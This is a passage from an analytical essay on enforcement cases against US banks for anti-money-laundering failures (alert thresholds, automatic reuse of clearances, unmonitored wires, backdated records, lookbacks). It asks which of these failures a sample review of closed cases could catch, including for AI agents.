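The closure error rate of 38% to 45% applies only to groups just under the threshold. The rate was probably much lower among groups that scored two or three points, just as it seems to have been much lower far below U.S. Bank's caps.

*What A $1.2 Billion Lesson Means For Your AI Strategy* (Crowley and Priamursky, 2026) reports the OCC's finding that between 2019 and 2023 the bank never escalated 18% to 44% of the suspicious activity its system had captured. If the OCC meant truly suspicious activity, the system's recall was between 56% and 82% before counting the activity it failed to capture. If the OCC meant everything the system flagged, some of that activity was harmless and recall was higher.

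After the bank lowered the threshold, a one-time lookback found nearly 8,900 SARs that it should have filed, covering nearly $4 billion of activity. The old threshold almost certainly missed more than that. The bank expected its new settings to add about 16,000 investigations a month, according to UA.News' *Bank of America was fined $1.2 billion for systemic violations*. If 38% of those led to SARs, the bank would file about 6,000 more reports a month and pass 8,900 in about six weeks. Either the lookback covered a short period, or the yield was much lower across all the new cases than just below the old threshold, or both.

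Legal 500 notes that many transactions fitting a pattern typical of Chinese money-laundering networks went through after the bank had lowered its threshold. Some customers made repeated credit card purchases, paid off strangers' cards and wired money to China "for goods". A lower threshold can help only if the system awards points for the right warning signs.

The system also covered cheques, money orders and similar instruments poorly. High-risk customers deposited tens of billions of dollars in them with almost no effective monitoring, and the bank did not separate money orders from the rest. Two online car-auction companies received over 680,000 money orders between October 2020 and May 2025, many with consecutive numbers and round amounts. The money orders formed about 220,000 suspicious groups worth over $660 million, an average of $3,000 a group. Buyers can avoid showing identification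 by keeping cash purchases of money orders below $3,000. The pattern matched a known scheme in which criminals buy cars with illegal cash and export them.

By 2022, one of the two companies had been the subject of more than 100 anti-money-laundering cases, and compliance staff recommended closing its accounts. The team that managed the relationship objected, calling the company "a large and valued client", and the bank adopted a plan to reduce the risk instead. Reviewing a sample of closed alerts would not have helped, because the alerts had worked and managers had overruled the people who acted on them.

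For several years, more than a third of the bank's investigations began with subpoenas, police inquiries and other outside events. The bank could have tracked this warning sign at almost no cost. However, the share also depends on how busy the police are, so a fall would not prove that monitoring had improved.

### Reusing an analyst's clearance

Event Processor selected which customers to investigate. According to Crowley and Priamursky, another part of the bank's software automatically released payments whenever an alert matched criteria that an analyst had previously cleared as a false positive.

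Suppose software stops a payment to a company called Delta Marine because a sanctioned shipping firm has a similar name. An analyst checks the addresses, sees that they are different companies and clears the payment. The software then releases every later payment that matches in the same way. This saves a lot of repeated checking, since the same customer may pay Delta Marine every week.

But if the analyst was wrong, the software repeats the mistake each time. A correct clearance can also become wrong later, for example if Delta Marine's owner sells it to someone under sanctions. Crowley and Priamursky point out that one analyst's decision can become a standing instruction with no written explanation.

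A bank can find such mistakes by sampling the automatic releases. If one bad clearance led to 300 of 30,000 releases, a random sample of 299 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The reviewer has to check whether the analyst should have cleared the original payment, because every release will pass if the reviewer checks only that the new payment matched the old one.

The bank could also make clearances expire, say after six months, or when either party's details or the sanctions list changes. It would have to weigh the extra alerts against the risk of repeating an old mistake.

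Crowley and Priamursky describe another shortcut, in which the bank scored structuring and some cash-machine activity at zero for certain exempt customers. This was probably the exemption that lets US banks skip the routine reports on cash transactions over $10,000 for some established businesses. The zero has some logic, since a customer who is exempt from the cash report has no reason to split deposits to avoid it. But the exemption doesn't cover SARs, and a business can qualify honestly and start laundering money later, in which case the zero removes some of the evidence that might have brought it to 20 points.

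Crowley and Priamursky found it unclear whether the bank used AI anywhere in its monitoring. The systems they describe followed fixed rules that people at the bank had programmed.

Legal 500's *U.S. Government Continues To Signal Sanctions Enforcement As A Priority* (2026) lists the causes of 475 apparent sanctions violations that OFAC settled for $11,662,930: payments that passed through blocked banks, poor prioritisation of screening alerts, late updates to watchlists, and human error. OFAC classed the violations as non-egregious, a category that carries lower penalties.

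### What it cost, and what it saved

FinCEN set its penalty at $1.2 billion and credited the OCC's $750 million against it, leaving $450 million for the Treasury, according to MundoNow's *Bank of America Fine Tops $1.21 Billion Over Anti-Money Laundering Failures* (2026). OFAC's settlement brought the total to just over $1.21 billion.

The bank told the press that it had invested billions of dollars in technology and assigned thousands of employees to fighting financial crime, according to KSAT's *US hits Bank of America with $1.2 billion fine* (2026). That may well be true, but its investigators could not examine cases that the threshold screened out.

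The bank seems to have kept the threshold high to avoid the cost of investigating. When it lowered the threshold, it expected its investigations to double and estimated that it would need about 750 more people, or one new employee for about every 21 extra investigations a month. FinCEN concluded that the bank had probably saved hundreds of millions of dollars in compliance costs. If each employee cost $100,000 a year, 750 of them would have cost $450 million over the six years from 2018 to 2023.

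On those figures, the penalty was about 2.7 times the saving. A bank that cared only about money would still expect to come out ahead if it thought the chance of such a penalty was below 37.5% ($450 million ÷ $1.2 billion). This calculation leaves out the cost of lookbacks, lawyers and lost reputation, which might change the answer. It also assumes that managers weigh the costs for the bank as a whole, but the person who would have to ask for 750 more staff may have left before a regulator acts.

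Staffing was a problem even for alerts that passed the threshold. In 2024 the bank had a backlog of 200,000 system-generated alerts with no investigator assigned. Nobody had closed these cases, so a sample of closures would have missed them too. A bank that reports its closure error rate but not its backlog can lower that rate by leaving difficult cases open.

### Wires that nobody monitored

UBS Financial Services, the Swiss bank's American brokerage, failed to monitor more than 50,000 foreign-currency wire transfers worth over $10 billion, according to the law firm Troutman. This failure came before any alert or case closure. FinCEN fined the brokerage $125 million in August 2026.

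FinCEN had already fined UBSFS $14.5 million in 2018, partly because the firm did not monitor foreign-currency wires properly. According to Miller & Chevalier's *FinCEN Imposes $125 Million Civil Penalty Against UBSFS*, the second penalty rested largely on the firm's failure to make changes after the first.

People reviewing the firm's closed alerts could not have noticed the missing wires, however carefully they worked. They could have found the gap by comparing wire counts in the payment and monitoring systems. This comparison costs little, and a bank should run it before paying for sample reviews.

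TD Bank had a much larger gap of the same kind. US prosecutors found that its American business had left 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024. TD pleaded guilty in October 2024 and agreed to pay roughly $3 billion. Even if the bank had closed every alert correctly, that would have shown little about its monitoring overall, because the alerts came from only 8% of its volume.

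### Backdated documents

Regulators can assess past reviews only if the records are genuine. In March 2026 FinCEN fined the broker Canaccord Genuity $80 million, the largest Bank Secrecy Act penalty against a broker-dealer until the UBS case five months later. Holland & Knight (2026) attribute part of the severity to nearly 400 documents that Canaccord allegedly backdated when regulators made inquiries. In their view, this turned long-standing compliance weaknesses into an aggravated case.

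If a bank relies on sample review, someone could backdate notes just before an examination to make missing reviews look as if they were done on time. Reliable dates on other records would make this harder. If the case system shows that nobody opened a file in April, a review note dated April is suspicious. If an outside party received a daily hash of the review log, the bank could not later insert a backdated note without causing a mismatch with the earlier hash.

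The case does not show that the firm's original decisions were wrong. An employee might backdate a note on a good decision because they forgot to write one at the time. But once a regulator knows that some records are false, it can no longer rely on the others to show which decisions were sound.

### Lookbacks that regulators order

Regulators often make a bank re-examine the activity it neglected. In December 2024, the OCC issued a cease-and-desist order that required Bank of America to conduct lookback reviews. It based the order partly on suspicious activity reports that the bank had filed late and an earlier deficiency that the bank had not corrected (OCC, 2024). More than a year later, the OCC found that the bank was still failing to escalate some alerts.

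FinCEN's October 2026 settlement requires the bank to work with an outside firm on a further review of past transactions, so that it can report what it missed. The bank must also hire a consultant to assess whether its monitoring works, and accept a separate independent review focused on drug cartels, Iran, Russia and the US-Mexico border.

If the old threshold had suppressed 16,000 investigations a month for six years, a complete lookback would involve about 1.15 million investigations. The 750 extra people would need another six years to do them, on top of their current work. The bank and its outside firm therefore have to choose where to look.

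Choosing groups by risk will find the most SARs, but the outside firm also needs a random sample of the rest to estimate how many remain. If 20 of a random 1,000 were reportable, the firm would estimate that about 2% of the unexamined groups were too, and the regulator could use that estimate to decide whether to extend the work.

A report that arrives years late is also less useful, because the money has usually moved and some of the accounts may no longer exist. It can still help the police connect people to an open investigation. But a lookback cannot undo the harm of a missed case the way an insurer can by paying a claim it wrongly denied.

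The bank pays the outside firm, which may want to be hired again. Regulators partly address this conflict of interest by approving the firm or reading its reports, but neither step ensures that its decisions are correct. An examiner could reread a random sample of the cases the firm closed, as federal staff reread the states' reviews of food assistance denials.

### Which of these failures a sample could have found

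The table indicates whether the failure would have appeared in a random sample of closed alerts or claims, the kind of review most banks carry out.

| Failure | How the system decided | Would a sample of closed cases include it? |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Bank's capped alerts | Fixed limits on numbers of alerts | No, because the activity never became an alert |
| Bank of America's denied card claims | Fixed set of flags | Yes |
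| Community Federal's closed alerts | Automated, but unclear whether by rules or AI | Yes |
| Merrill's and Bank of America's groups below 20 points | Fixed points and threshold | Only if the bank listed these groups as closures |
| Bank of America's reused clearances | Fixed rule | Only if the bank logged each automatic release as a closure |
| UBS's foreign-currency wires | Gap in automated monitoring | No, because the wires were unmonitored |

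Only two of the six problems were certain to appear in an ordinary sample. Finding the other four required below-the-line tests, better logs or a comparison between systems. A bank that buys an AI agent and carefully samples its closures could still have all four in the systems around the agent.

Finding the failure was often not enough to get it fixed. U.S. Bank, Merrill and Bank of America had all run tests that exposed the missed cases, and UBS had an order from its regulator. In each case, managers already knew what better statistics would have shown.

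### Whether the lessons carry over to AI

Crowley and Priamursky argue that AI tools are riskier still, because Bank of America's system went wrong for almost seven years even though people could read its rules, and an AI tool's reasoning is harder to check. Their conclusion may be right, but these cases support it only weakly. Bank of America's staff could read the threshold and their tests measured what it was missing, so the failure did not last that long because the rules were too hard to understand. Reviewing a sample of the cases an AI agent closed would give the same sort of evidence, and reviewers would not need to understand how the model works.

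Such an error would be harder to correct in an opaque system. Once Bank of America knew that 20 points was too high, it could lower the number and work out how many more cases would follow. A bank whose AI agent dismisses too many cases may have to change the instructions, the data or the model, and then test again for new problems.

AI could also weaken the motive behind these failures. U.S. Bank and Bank of America both seem to have suppressed alerts because the people who review them are expensive. If an agent can do most of an investigation, a bank can afford to look at far more of the activity below its old thresholds. At 17 seconds each, sixteen thousand extra investigations a month would take a single copy of an agent about three days.

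But the bank might not want those investigations. It could leave the threshold alone and use the agent to handle existing cases more cheaply. And if the agent escalates many more cases, the bank may again be tempted to tune the software to produce only as many as its staff can handle.

### Why the record cannot show how common failures are

The published cases show that these failures happen even at large banks with big compliance departments, but not how many banks have them. A case becomes public only if something goes wrong, a regulator discovers it, and the regulator issues a public order instead of a private instruction. Much of what US bank examiners find stays confidential.

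The United States has over 4,000 banks, and regulators publish only a small number of major money-laundering cases each year. The small number could mean either that most banks manage their alerts well or that most bad practice goes undetected.

Selection can also distort the pattern among the published cases. In several of them, internal tests had revealed the problem and managers ignored the results. This might be typical of banks, but such results also make a case much easier for a regulator to prove, particularly when it wants to show that the bank acted wilfully.

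Suppose 100 banks have a serious fault in their monitoring. At 50 of them, managers ignored a test that revealed the fault. The other 50 have never tested. Regulators bring public cases against 20 of the banks that ignored a test and two of the banks that never tested. Ignored tests would appear in 20 of the 22 published cases, or 91%, although only half of the faulty banks had ignored one. Someone who read only the published orders would think that banks usually know about their failures, and would underestimate how many have never tested.

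A manager might conclude from the Merrill and Bank of America cases that it is safer not to test, because a test leaves evidence. U.S. Bank's settlement suggests otherwise, since stopping its tests became part of the case against it. But a bank that had never tested would have left less evidence and might have faced a smaller penalty. Regulators could reduce the incentive to avoid testing by treating a failure to test as seriously as ignoring a bad result.

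Enforcement records also reflect the government's priorities. The Treasury emphasised national security in its case against Bank of America, and Troutman notes that the independent review FinCEN required at UBS covers four national security priorities. Fraud against local pensioners might attract less attention even if a bank missed just as much of it. The government has also become interested in whether banks wrongly close customers' accounts. Gibson Dunn's *Mid-Year Developments in Anti-Money Laundering in 2026* (2026) describes reports that federal prosecutors have subpoenaed banks for the names of customers whose accounts they closed, and the reasons.

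The enforcement records also describe old practices. Bank of America's threshold dates from before 2018, and U.S. Bank's caps date from 2009. If a bank introduces a faulty AI agent in 2026 and someone notices the fault, an order about it may not appear until the 2030s.

Regulators already have some of the information needed to estimate how common failures are. Their examiners sample closed alerts and decisions not to file at banks that are not under suspicion. If examiners drew some of those samples at random and recorded the results the same way everywhere, regulators could publish a national closure error rate without naming any bank. The US government already publishes such error rates for denials of food assistance and unemployment benefits.
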